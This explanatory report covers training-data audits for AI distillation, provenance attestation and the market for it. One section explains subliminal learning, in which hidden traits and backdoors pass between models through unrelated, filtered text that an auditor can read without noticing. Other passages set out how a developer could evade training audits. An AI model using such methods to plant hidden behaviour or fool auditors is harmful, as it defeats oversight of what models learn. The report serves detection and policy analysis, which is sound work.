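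A dishonest developer might instead train on Claude's answers and then construct a dataset without them that leads to nearly the same weights. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues require the developer to generate the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. Changing one character of the dataset produces a completely different order, so the developer can't keep adjusting a fake dataset until it produces the right weights.

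### Data left out and data added

Retraining is expensive, so the auditor first looks for cheaper signs of cheating. A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. For a document $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, the advantage is

$$M(d,W) = \text{average loss on unseen text} - \text{loss on } d$$

If the model trained on a document, $M$ should jump at the next checkpoint. The auditor measures the same change for unseen documents and finds the level that 10% of them fall below. Suppose only 1% of the documents the model trained on fall below that level. If the developer secretly skipped half a segment, about 5.5% of its documents would fall below it (half of 1% plus half of 10%). Dividing 5.5% by 10% gives 0.55, an upper limit on the share of the segment that the developer skipped. In the experiments,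 this test could tell complete segments from ones with as little as 5% missing.

Secretly added data is the greater concern in distillation, and the memorisation test can't find it because the auditor doesn't know which documents to look for. Choi and colleagues added either 50% more web text or 5% more text from the code-sharing site GitHub to one segment. The test didn't detect the addition, but the weights moved unusually far in that segment, and retraining confirmed the mismatch. A developer could hide the unusual movement by leaving out some declared data to make room for the secret data. Choi and colleagues also acknowledge that their method would miss a modest addition to a few segments.

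Distilled text can be a very small share of a model's training data. Ten billion tokens of a teacher's answers would be 0.05% of the data for a model trained on 20 trillion tokens. But a developer would probably use them in fine-tuning, so an auditor looking for distillation should retrain the fine-tuning segments first.

The experiments used a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and published checkpoints of models with up to 1 billion. The new tests examined 1% of the data and cost 1.3% as much as the original training, not counting any retraining, which would be $1.3 million for a $100 million training run. The auditor would also see the developer's data, weights and code, and would need hardware that could reproduce parts of the run.

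The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own training text as it goes, so nobody can fix the data in advance. That leaves out the use of a competitor's model to grade answers. This gap has widened since 2023 as developers have relied more on reinforcement learning.

### Newer checks

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that records every update to the weights instead of occasional checkpoints. Saving all the weights each time would be far too slow, so the software computes a small summary of them, hashes it together with the training data for that update, and links the signed records in a chain. It repeats a random 1% of the updates to check that the listed data produces the recorded change.

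Large-scale distillation would be hard to hide from such a check. Suppose a developer falsifies the records of 2,500 updates, enough to train on 10 billion tokens at 4 million per update. If the check exposes every falsified update it repeats, the chance that it misses all of them is $0.99^{2500}$, or about one in 80 billion. With only 100 falsified updates, the chance rises to 37%.

In their experiments, Liu and Sharma detected added, removed and substituted data almost every time when there was enough of it to affect the model. They found that the 2023 statistical tests could not reliably detect additions. On a model with 2 billion parameters, their method made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory. The practical version relies on a scrambled program that signs the records on the developer's own machine. It assumes that the developer can't forge that program's behaviour,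 though a company facing sanctions would have a strong reason to try.

Their records also let an outsider check whether the training data contained a particular text. In principle, Anthropic could search a competitor's record for answers it had logged, without seeing the rest of the data. But the search finds only exact matches, so a distiller could defeat it by rewording the answers.

Other researchers rely on protected hardware, which can sign evidence about the software it runs. In *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), training runs entirely inside a protected processor and a protected AI chip. The hardware signs hashes of the dataset, the settings and the finished model, so the auditor doesn't have to retrain anything or read the data. Training GPT-2 this way took between 0.014% and 5.61% longer than on the same protected machine without these measurements. The lower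 figure applies when the dataset fits in protected memory. Otherwise, the software has to hash each document as the model reads it. Chantasantitam and colleagues used a single AI chip and left training across many machines, which every frontier model requires, to future work.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that avoids that restriction by training on ordinary chips and using protected hardware only for spot checks. The system is designed for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model they aren't allowed to see. The company records hashes as it trains, and the customer later chooses small blocks of the work for the protected hardware to repeat. On models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, training took 11% to 36% longer.

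Detection depends heavily on which blocks the customer checks. When a dishonest company had replaced 10% of the training examples, checking a random 20% of all blocks caught the replacement 36% of the time. Checking only 10% of the blocks where data enters the model caught it 98% of the time. The main drawback is storage. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the records took up at least 179 gigabytes per 2,048 examples, so a million examples would need about 87 terabytes.

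*Attestable Audits* (2025) uses protected hardware to run safety benchmarks without exposing the model. This could support a claim about a model's score, but not about its training data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says proof-of-training methods still need research and development. It also describes chips that would count all the computing they do, so a developer could show it had done no other training. All of these methods are much further along for small models than for frontier ones.

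### An accurate record and a false statement

Even if these checks worked perfectly, they would show only which files the developer used. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what a signed training record should contain, including dataset names and hashes, the code, the settings, the type of chip, and the start and end times. The list has no entry for who or what wrote the text in the datasets.

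Suppose a developer, Elm, buys 100,000 worked solutions to physics problems from a supplier, Juniper, which promises in the contract that physicists wrote them all. Juniper pays its physicists per solution, and some of them save time by pasting the problems into Claude. They submit 20,000 of Claude's solutions as their own. Elm checks a sample, finds the physics correct and trains on the whole set. It then signs the statement "We trained this model on no other company's outputs."

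An auditor examines the claim.

1. The hash of Juniper's file matches the one in Elm's record.
2. Retraining the selected segments reproduces Elm's checkpoints.
3. The tests find no missing or added data.
4. Elm's accounts show no payments to Anthropic or to any reseller.

Elm passes every check and hasn't lied, but its statement is false because its model has trained on about 40 million tokens of Claude's text, assuming 2,000 tokens per solution. The same thing can happen to a developer that collects web pages, since people publish chatbots' answers without labelling them.

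A dishonest developer can exploit this by showing the auditor Claude's answers but listing them as human writing, or by buying them from a supplier without asking questions. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) suggests that direct attacks may be simple to stop, but that purchases of other people's conversations with a model remain hard to detect. Resellers are an obvious source of these conversations because the prompts and answers pass through their servers.

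An audit is therefore much better than a bare declaration at exposing some kinds of deception, but not others.

| What happened | Signed declaration alone | Audited training record |
|---|---|---|
| Elm trained on Claude's answers and left them out of the record | Doesn't reveal it | Would probably reveal it |
| Elm listed Claude's answers as human writing | Doesn't reveal it | Reveals it only if payments, accounts or the text itself give it away |
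| Juniper deceived Elm | Doesn't reveal it | Would probably not reveal it |

An auditor with access to Juniper's solutions could run Anthropic's watermark detector on them. This test would be far more sensitive than looking for an inherited watermark in Elm's model, but it would still miss solutions that Claude wrote before Anthropic began watermarking its output, or that the physicists had thoroughly reworded.

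Elm could avoid the problem by signing a narrower statement: "We did not request or knowingly buy another company's outputs for training." The auditor can check most of that against accounts, payments and contracts. The word "knowingly" makes the statement safe to sign, but it gives a developer a reason not to ask its suppliers where their text came from.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

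Even a buyer who doesn't care about a contract dispute between two AI companies has a practical reason to ask which models wrote the training data, because a student model can pick up a teacher model's traits from text unrelated to those traits.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the experiment in which Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a love of cats, and had it respond to unrelated requests, such as continuing lists of numbers. They then trained a student model on the responses and asked it about animals. The student had acquired the teacher's preference, even when the researchers had filtered out every explicit reference to the animal. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), later studies found that backdoors, hidden triggers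 that change a model's behaviour, can spread the same way. An auditor could therefore read Elm's training data and miss the problem.

The original finding held only when the teacher and student shared a base model, the general model that developers fine-tune into more specialised ones. Giving the teacher a love of cats changes its weights, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student that starts from the same weights can match those numbers most easily by changing its own weights in a similar direction, so it picks up the love of cats too. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) still argues that the starting weights must be identical.

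More recent experiments suggest that sharing a base model makes the effect much stronger but isn't necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026) trained many small students on lists of numbers from teachers that favoured a particular animal. They counted the students that favoured the animal more than every comparison student did. The comparison students learned from the numbers of a teacher without the preference.

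| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median increase among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model family | 14% | 2.5 |

Tang and colleagues also cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary filtered text, which is closer to what distillers collect. But their own experiments, on models with at most about a billion parameters, suggest that a Chinese developer's model would pick up few hidden traits from Claude, because the two have different base models.

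The risk of passing on a hidden trait is greatest when a developer trains a model on text from another version of the same model. This practice is common and usually authorised. A declaration that covers only other companies' outputs would therefore omit the most likely sources of hidden traits.

### Who asks for a declaration

Guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) required US federal agencies to update their purchasing policies by March 2026. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* explains that suppliers must tell agencies how a language model is built, trained and modified. ExecutiveGov reports that agencies may ask about pretraining and post-training but should avoid demanding weights or other sensitive technical data. An agency could therefore ask whether a supplier had distilled another company's model,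 but it might struggle to obtain the records needed to check the answer. The guidance also exempts models acquired under free, open-source licences, which may include some of the models that American officials say Chinese companies produced by distillation.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many federal agencies, drafted a contract clause on AI in March. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defines American AI systems as those "developed and produced in the United States". A model trained in California on Claude's answers without Anthropic's permission would meet that definition. After strong objections from industry, GSA proposed a heavily revised clause in June that focuses on protecting data, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

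Members of Congress have proposed broader disclosure. A June amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have suppliers of military AI list the models in each system, including pretrained and fine-tuned ones. A supplier might leave out a teacher model because it isn't part of the finished system. The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would direct the Federal Trade Commission to set rules for publishing information about training data. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, H.R. 8283, the bill aimed most directly at distillation, relies on government assessments.

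None of these federal rules and proposals appears to require a developer to state whether it distilled another company's model. Buyers can ask in their own questionnaires, but without a right to audit, they will get only an unsupported statement. They would learn more by asking which models wrote, graded or filtered the training data, and which parts came from suppliers that couldn't answer that question. Elm could answer truthfully, and the buyer would at least know that nobody had checked who wrote Juniper's solutions.

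## Nick Vincent's proposal for attestations from training data to finished product

In April 2026, Nick Vincent proposed on the blog Data Leverage that signed records should connect a finished AI product to the people who wrote its training data and reviewed its answers. Developers publish very little about who wrote their training data, and most buyers choose a model by its answers, price and reputation. Vincent wants buyers to value the records enough to pay for them. A distiller who copied a model's answers would then still lack the records, which would be part of what customers were buying.

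### Blocking data or making its history valuable

Vincent contrasts two strategies for improving the market for data. "Data protection" means stopping others from scraping, distilling or reusing data, through laws, platform rules, technical barriers or poisoning (spoiling data so that it harms models trained on it). Account bans, hidden reasoning and altered answers all fit this definition. An "attestation-forward" strategy aims to get buyers and regulators to care about verified relationships, so that a company gains less by taking data without asking.

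The argument rests on the economics of information. It is hard to keep charging for a textbook chapter, because a million people can use it at once and anyone with a copy can pass it on. But only the author or publisher can truthfully agree to its use in a particular model. OpenMined's *Why Blocking, Licensing & Pay-to-Access Are Insufficient* makes the related point that once a developer has trained a model on a publisher's text, the publisher can no longer measure how much the model uses the text, or withdraw it.

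Vincent wants creators to keep their protection. They are unlikely to join a market if they expect developers to scrape their work anyway, so someone has to enforce limits on scraping before a market can form. But a publisher that can charge for a signed attestation of its relationship with a developer may be able to leave the text itself open. For example, researchers could use a collection of medical texts for free, while a company that wanted to advertise its use of the collection would have to pay.

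### Four linked records

The proposal's basic unit is a verifiable record of who contributed what, in what role, to which model or output, and who checked it. Vincent describes four kinds of record and gives samples for a medical model.

| Record | Example | Signer |
|---|---|---|
| Training contribution | A doctor wrote a cardiology chapter, and the developer used it in pretraining under a licence | The chapter's publisher |
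| Evaluation | A doctor with 20 years' experience reviewed 100 of the model's outputs on 10 health tasks | An evaluation organisation |
| Output provenance | A particular answer came from a particular version of the model | The model's provider |
| Downstream use | The developer of a health app used the model to write code and draft documentation | The app's developer |

All four have the same basic fields, including the claim, the evidence for it, the signer, the verifier, the date and links to other records. Developers could store them in C2PA's format or another signed format.

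Suppose a clinic is considering the health app and wants to know what lies behind it. The clinic

1. opens the app's record, which names the model and links to an answer that the app's developer used;
2. checks the provider's signature on that answer, which confirms the exact version of the model;
3. follows a link from that version to the evaluation, and sees who reviewed it and how many outputs they read;
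4. follows another link to the training contributions, and finds the cardiology chapter, its licence and its author's qualification.

The sample records don't quite allow this yet. The app's record names the model as GPT-6.0-med1000, but the answer it links to came from "model-x", so a careful checker would reject the chain. This is only a slip in an illustration, but real chains will join records from several organisations and probably contain many such mismatches. The links are also plain names, such as "eval-report-77", so whoever stores the reports could replace a poor one with a better one under the same name, unless the link included the report's hash.

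The chapter's contribution to training is harder to verify. A publisher can vouch for the author and the licence, but only the developer knows whether it trained the model on the chapter. The sample record therefore names an outside auditor, who would have to check the developer's training record. Researchers have shown how to do that only for small models.

Vincent would start with evaluation, because it has more money and momentum than efforts to document training data. Organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute already test frontier models and publish results. He expects developers' descriptions of their training data to stay short and vague until the law on using other people's work is clearer.

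When Cursor, a maker of AI programming tools, launched its Composer 2 model, it didn't mention that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to VentureBeat, a developer discovered this within hours by intercepting Cursor's network traffic and reading the model's name. A downstream-use record would have disclosed the base model, but Cursor would have had to sign the record itself. A voluntary scheme can expose this kind of omission only if buyers treat a missing record as a warning.

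### Why a copied model would be worth less

If customers pay only for answers, a distiller can charge less and take customers from the teacher's developer. But the distiller can't truthfully claim the teacher's records for the student, because the doctors reviewed the teacher's outputs, not the student's, and the authors agreed to the use of their work in the teacher. If customers value that review and consent, the copy is worth less to them even when its answers are just as good, and the distiller earns less from copying.

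Suppose an attested service costs $20 a month and a copy costs $8. The table shows how much a buyer must value the records, under different assumptions, to stay with the attested service.

| Situation | Attested service | Copy | The buyer stays if the records are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answers are equally good | $20 | $8 | More than $12 |
| The copy's answers are worth $5 less to the buyer | $20 | $8 | More than $7 |
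| An insurer charges the buyer $10 a month extra for using the copy | $20 | $18 in total | More than $2 |
| The buyer's employer forbids models without records | $20 | Not allowed | Any amount |
| The copier obtains equally good records and raises its price by $3 | $20 | $11 | The records make no difference, and the buyer saves $9 by switching |

Vincent concedes that when a competitor offers similar or better answers for less, "many buyers will still switch regardless of cleaner provenance". He claims only that attestation can give honest developers something distinctive to sell. He expects this to matter most for products such as health advice, where people pay partly for peace of mind.

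Vincent doesn't fully address the problem in the last row of the table. A distiller can sign its own model's answers, disclose which apps use the model and hire doctors to review it. It can also license the same cardiology chapter, train on it and truthfully record that it did. None of the four records would show that the distiller also trained on a million of Claude's answers, because they list what people contributed and can't show that nothing else was used. To exclude distilled models, developers would also have to declare that they used no other company's outputs, which is very hard to verify.

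Records would still raise a copier's costs. Vincent estimates that a thorough medical review would cost $30 million, about 60 times what all the answers reported in Anthropic's February disclosure might have cost ($480,000). But the original developer has to pay for a review too, so the copier would keep the advantage of skipping much of the research.

A separate economic model helps to show how much the records would have to be worth when the copy is somewhat worse. Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, describe a market with one established developer and one distiller. Each buyer has a sensitivity to quality, $s$, and a model of quality $q$ at price $p$ is worth $sq-p$ to that buyer. The buyer picks whichever model is worth more, or neither if both are worth less than nothing. Origin plays no part in the choice. If every buyer also values the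 established developer's records at $r$ dollars, that developer keeps the buyers for whom

$$s \ge \frac{p_1-p_2-r}{q_1-q_2}$$

where 1 marks the original and 2 marks the copy. Suppose the prices are again $20 and $8, the qualities are 40 and 24, and buyers' sensitivities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Without records, 25% of buyers choose the original, 42% choose the copy and 33% buy neither. If the records are worth $4 to everyone, the original's share doubles to 50% and the copy's falls to 17%.

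So modest records could matter a lot when the copy is clearly worse, though this calculation holds prices fixed and a real distiller would probably respond by charging less. The cost of the records might also raise the original's price. Sen and colleagues find that when buyers' sensitivities are spread evenly, raising that price from a low level leads the competitor to distil more. Above a certain price, further increases lead it to distil less, because it can attract customers with a cheap model of lower quality.

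They also find that distillation can benefit users by bringing a better competing model to the market. If a provider can detect distillation reliably, a large enough penalty stops it, but the established developer can then charge monopoly prices. Attestation could be less restrictive because it would leave the cheaper model on sale to people who don't need records. In their model, the developer can also respond by distilling its own cheaper version to compete with the copier. That version could keep truthful links to the original's training contributions, but it would need a new evaluation.

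### What buyers seem to value

There is little direct evidence on whether buyers would pay for such records. The closest experiment on origin alone is discouraging. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran three studies with 1,025 participants. People designed some computer games with an AI agent, an AI designed others alone, and participants said how much they would pay to play them. When buyers didn't know who had designed each game, they offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for people's. When they did know, the gap was 6.0 cents, and the drop from 6.8 cents could easily be chance. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no detectable difference either.

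This counts against the idea that buyers value human work for its own sake, at least in a cheap game. But the participants tried each game before naming a price, so they could judge its quality without knowing its origin. A patient often can't tell whether medical advice is good even after following it. Records could be more valuable for medical advice, because they would give the patient information that the advice itself doesn't.

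Surveys give an idea of the sums involved. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, asked 1,999 American users of AI assistants to choose between hypothetical plans with different prices and privacy terms. Their choices implied the following monthly values:

| Feature | Average value |
|---|---|
| No human reads the user's conversations | $11.20 |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 |
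| No training on the user's conversations | $2.97 |

Each is below the $12 that records would have to be worth in the simplest case above. For highly sensitive tasks, users valued keeping human readers out at $15.24, which supports Vincent's expectation that people pay more for assurance when the stakes are higher. But these were hypothetical choices about privacy. Although more than 80% of users were concerned about how companies used their conversations, only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection. Price was the main reason for 38% of choices.

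Users value keeping human readers out of their conversations, which also affects how developers could produce evaluation records. Doctors can review invented cases without threatening anyone's privacy. Reviews of real conversations would be more realistic, but they require a human to read them, which is what Zou's respondents would pay most to avoid.

Studies of certification labels have had mixed results. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one experiment in which labels increased users' trust in AI and another that found no evidence of an effect. One explanation is that labels work best for moderately trustworthy systems. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) describes a version of this theory in which labels stop helping once a system is trustworthy enough. If that is right, the best-known developers may gain less from records than newcomers would, even though they have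 the most to lose from distillation. Many people already trust well-known assistants they don't use. In Zou's survey, 54% of people who knew of ChatGPT but didn't use it ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, and the figure for Gemini was 60%.

Companies' behaviour supports Vincent's concession. In August 2026 Harvey, a legal software company valued at $15.5 billion, announced Tenet, which its *Tenet Research Preview* openly describes as Kimi K3 with further training for long legal tasks. Less than four weeks earlier, the White House had accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. The preview promotes Tenet's performance and cost-efficiency. According to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*, Harvey hired lawyers to invent disputes and case files and to grade how well models reasoned through them.

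Vincent expects records to matter in markets like legal work, which is confidential and where mistakes are expensive. Harvey paid for expert review but used the base model despite the accusation about its training. A buyer could reasonably make the same choice, since the lawyers' grades are better evidence of how well Tenet handles a contract than the origin of Kimi K3's training data is. Harvey is a supplier, though, so the case doesn't show how many law firms accepted its choice.

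Other companies are also trying cheaper models. Semafor's *Momentum builds for Chinese models* (2026) reports that the data company Snowflake added models from DeepSeek and Z.AI to its platform, and can automatically send customers' tasks to them when they are the cheapest or best option. But *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) found that open models were still far from the norm in business. They were more popular in highly regulated industries, perhaps because a company can run them on its own machines and keep its data there.

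### Law, insurance and procurement

If most buyers won't pay for records voluntarily, the proposal depends on organizations that can make undocumented models more expensive or ban them. Vincent names regulators, insurers and large purchasers, and also points to developers' interest in setting their products apart.

Vincent wants governments to approve a few compatible formats, approve a credible way to decide who counts as a verifier, and require records in certain settings. He also proposes using consumer protection law against false claims about provenance and evaluation. A developer that expects a fine for lying has more reason to sign only accurate statements.

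Existing law can leave gaps in the chain of attestations. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that modifies another company's model takes on the provider's duties only if the change is significant. The European Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of about a third of the computing used for the original training. The Next Web considers Harvey's changes to Moonshot's model almost certainly far below that. A European law firm that used Tenet, Harvey's modified model, would therefore rely on documentation that begins with Moonshot in Beijing, and Moonshot, the company accused of distillation, would be responsible for most of the evidence about the model's origin.

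Insurers could change a buyer's calculation without a new law, as in the example of the $10 surcharge. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* proposes that insurers ask businesses to document how they govern their AI, much as cyber insurers already set minimum requirements. But some insurers are moving towards refusing to cover AI risks. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports growing interest in three standard clauses that exclude these risks from commercial liability policies. A business whose policy excludes AI would get no discount for choosing a documented model. An expert interviewed in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* could not confirm that AI governance was yet a standard or decisive factor in insurers' decisions.

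Procurement is probably the quickest route. A hospital group can make evaluation records a condition of a contract, and one large contract may be worth more to a developer than thousands of subscriptions. Large customers can also afford staff to read the records.

### Visible work and professional standards

Attestation would give developers a commercial reason to disclose more, whereas most defences against distillation give them a reason to disclose less. A buyer could find out how many qualified people contributed to a model, who checked their work, which sources the developer licensed and which version the evaluators tested. But developers would prefer to publish flattering records. A developer might advertise a licensed medical textbook and omit a collection of pirated books, so buyers would also need to know how much of the training data the records covered.

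The records would also make the people behind the data more visible. Large owners of text now negotiate licences in private. Vincent cites a reported deal in which Google pays Reddit roughly $60 million a year for its users' posts. Other developers hire individuals by the task or the hour. On the research platform Prolific, people who label web data typically earn about $12 an hour. In either case, the finished model usually comes with no record of who did the work.

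One person's post or review normally changes a large model too little for anyone to measure its value. Vincent therefore wants contributors to bargain in groups, through unions, cooperatives, professional associations or what he calls data guilds. A developer can buy a collection of text once but needs new reviews whenever it changes the model, so an organised group of reviewers would have repeated chances to negotiate.

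In a follow-up on Data Leverage, Vincent argues that evaluation is already forcing developers to form relationships they skipped when they scraped the web. To make a credible claim about a model's medical ability, a developer needs fresh cases and judgements from doctors, whom companies such as Mercor now recruit. Once these judgements are no longer useful for testing, they may become valuable training data, so the developer could recover some of their cost.

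This trend could help workers or make them easier to control. Vincent fears that a few companies will assign knowledge work to insecure gig workers and track everything they produce. He would prefer competing guilds that set standards, bargain over pay and settle disagreements about quality. Signed records could be used in either system. As Vincent concedes, making work visible doesn't ensure that anyone pays for it, and workers also need contracts, laws or organisations that can enforce their terms. The experiment with computer games suggests that they shouldn't rely on consumers' sympathy either. Their bargaining power is more likely to come from developers' need for expert judgement.

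Professional bodies could improve that judgement. Suppose a medical association lets its members sign reviews in its name. If some members approve dangerous answers, developers and hospitals will stop trusting the association's signature, and its other members will lose work. The association therefore has a reason to train reviewers, check samples of their work and exclude careless ones. A company that pays anonymous reviewers by the task has less to lose, and some of its reviewers may paste the cases into a chatbot.

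This mechanism suits doctors because they have licences, examinations and existing associations. Vincent believes the same logic applies to many other kinds of knowledge work, but the mechanism would take longer to establish for programmers or people who write product reviews, who often have no body that can certify or discipline them.

### The cost of reviewing a medical model

Vincent illustrates the amount of expert work involved with a rough calculation. A rigorous review might cover 30 medical specialties, with 1,000 cases in each and 10 doctors reviewing every case:

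$$30 \times 1{,}000 \times 10 = 300{,}000 \text{ reviews}$$

The reviews would take 150,000 hours at half an hour each, and would cost $30 million at $200 an hour. The total excludes the cost of designing the cases, resolving disagreements and managing the project.

Reviewing more cases reduces uncertainty. If a doctor reads 100 randomly chosen answers and finds no dangerous ones, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be almost 3%, at the 95% confidence level. With 30,000 cases and no dangerous answers, that upper limit falls to about 0.01%. Having 10 doctors review each case makes it less likely that they all miss the same mistake, and shows where doctors disagree.

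The $30 million covers one version of one model. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within about five months, so full reviews of all three would have cost $90 million. Developers could save money by repeating only part of the review after a small update. But they would have to disclose that the review was partial, because a buyer could otherwise mistake an old version's record for evidence about the new one.

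### Objections and replies

Vincent raises most of the main objections himself, including that companies will pursue whatever number buyers notice. If "words written by doctors" became a selling point, a developer could add doctors' social media posts to its training data. Vincent replies that careful design and strict professional bodies would limit such gaming, but accepts that some is inevitable.

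An example in his post shows that a large number can be uninformative. OpenAI promoted ChatGPT Health by reporting that 260 physicians had given feedback on model outputs more than 600,000 times, or about 2,300 times per physician. At half an hour each, every physician would have worked for more than 1,150 hours, or about 29 full-time weeks, so many of the reviews were probably much quicker. Quick feedback can still be useful, but a buyer needs to know how long the reviews took and what the physicians checked before comparing the total with another company's.

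Buyers might also mistake provenance for correctness. A model can train on an excellent cardiology chapter and still recommend the wrong dose. Vincent responds that records should supplement direct checks of a model's answers, and that medical organisations should make sure the claims are sound. Careful wording would also help. "A doctor reviewed 100 of this model's answers in March" is less likely to mislead a patient than a "doctor-approved" badge, which might seem to cover the answer on the screen.

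Vincent acknowledges that attestation would move some power from AI developers to auditors and certifiers, who might form cartels, demand unnecessary credentials or gain too much influence over their regulators. His answer is that regulators and consumers would have to keep deciding whom to trust and by what standards. This describes the problem more than it solves it, especially if developers can choose and pay their own certifiers, who would then have a reason to be lenient. A regulator could weaken that incentive by assigning certifiers at random.

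Small developers would find the cost much harder to bear. Spread over a year, a $30 million review costs $2.50 per subscriber each month for a company with a million subscribers, and $250 for one with 10,000. Companies that use the same open model could share one review, but any company that trained the model further would have a new version to test. Open projects that publish their training data have an advantage with training records, because anyone can inspect the data. A fair scheme might accept smaller reviews for less risky uses, and public funding could pay for reviews of widely used open models.

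Privacy limits how much the records can reveal. Vincent proposes selective disclosure, which means proving part of a record to a chosen party without revealing the rest. The public might see how many doctors took part, while an auditor could see their names and contracts. In his sample evaluation record, only auditors can see the list of reviewed outputs, which makes it harder for a developer to train its model on the test.

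But removing a name doesn't always make the author anonymous. The sample training record omits the doctor's name but publicly gives the publisher, the subject and a chapter number, so anyone with the publisher's catalogue could probably identify the author. If the publisher removed those details as well, the public would know only that some doctor had written something in the training data, which is too vague to distinguish a careful developer from one that only claims to be careful.
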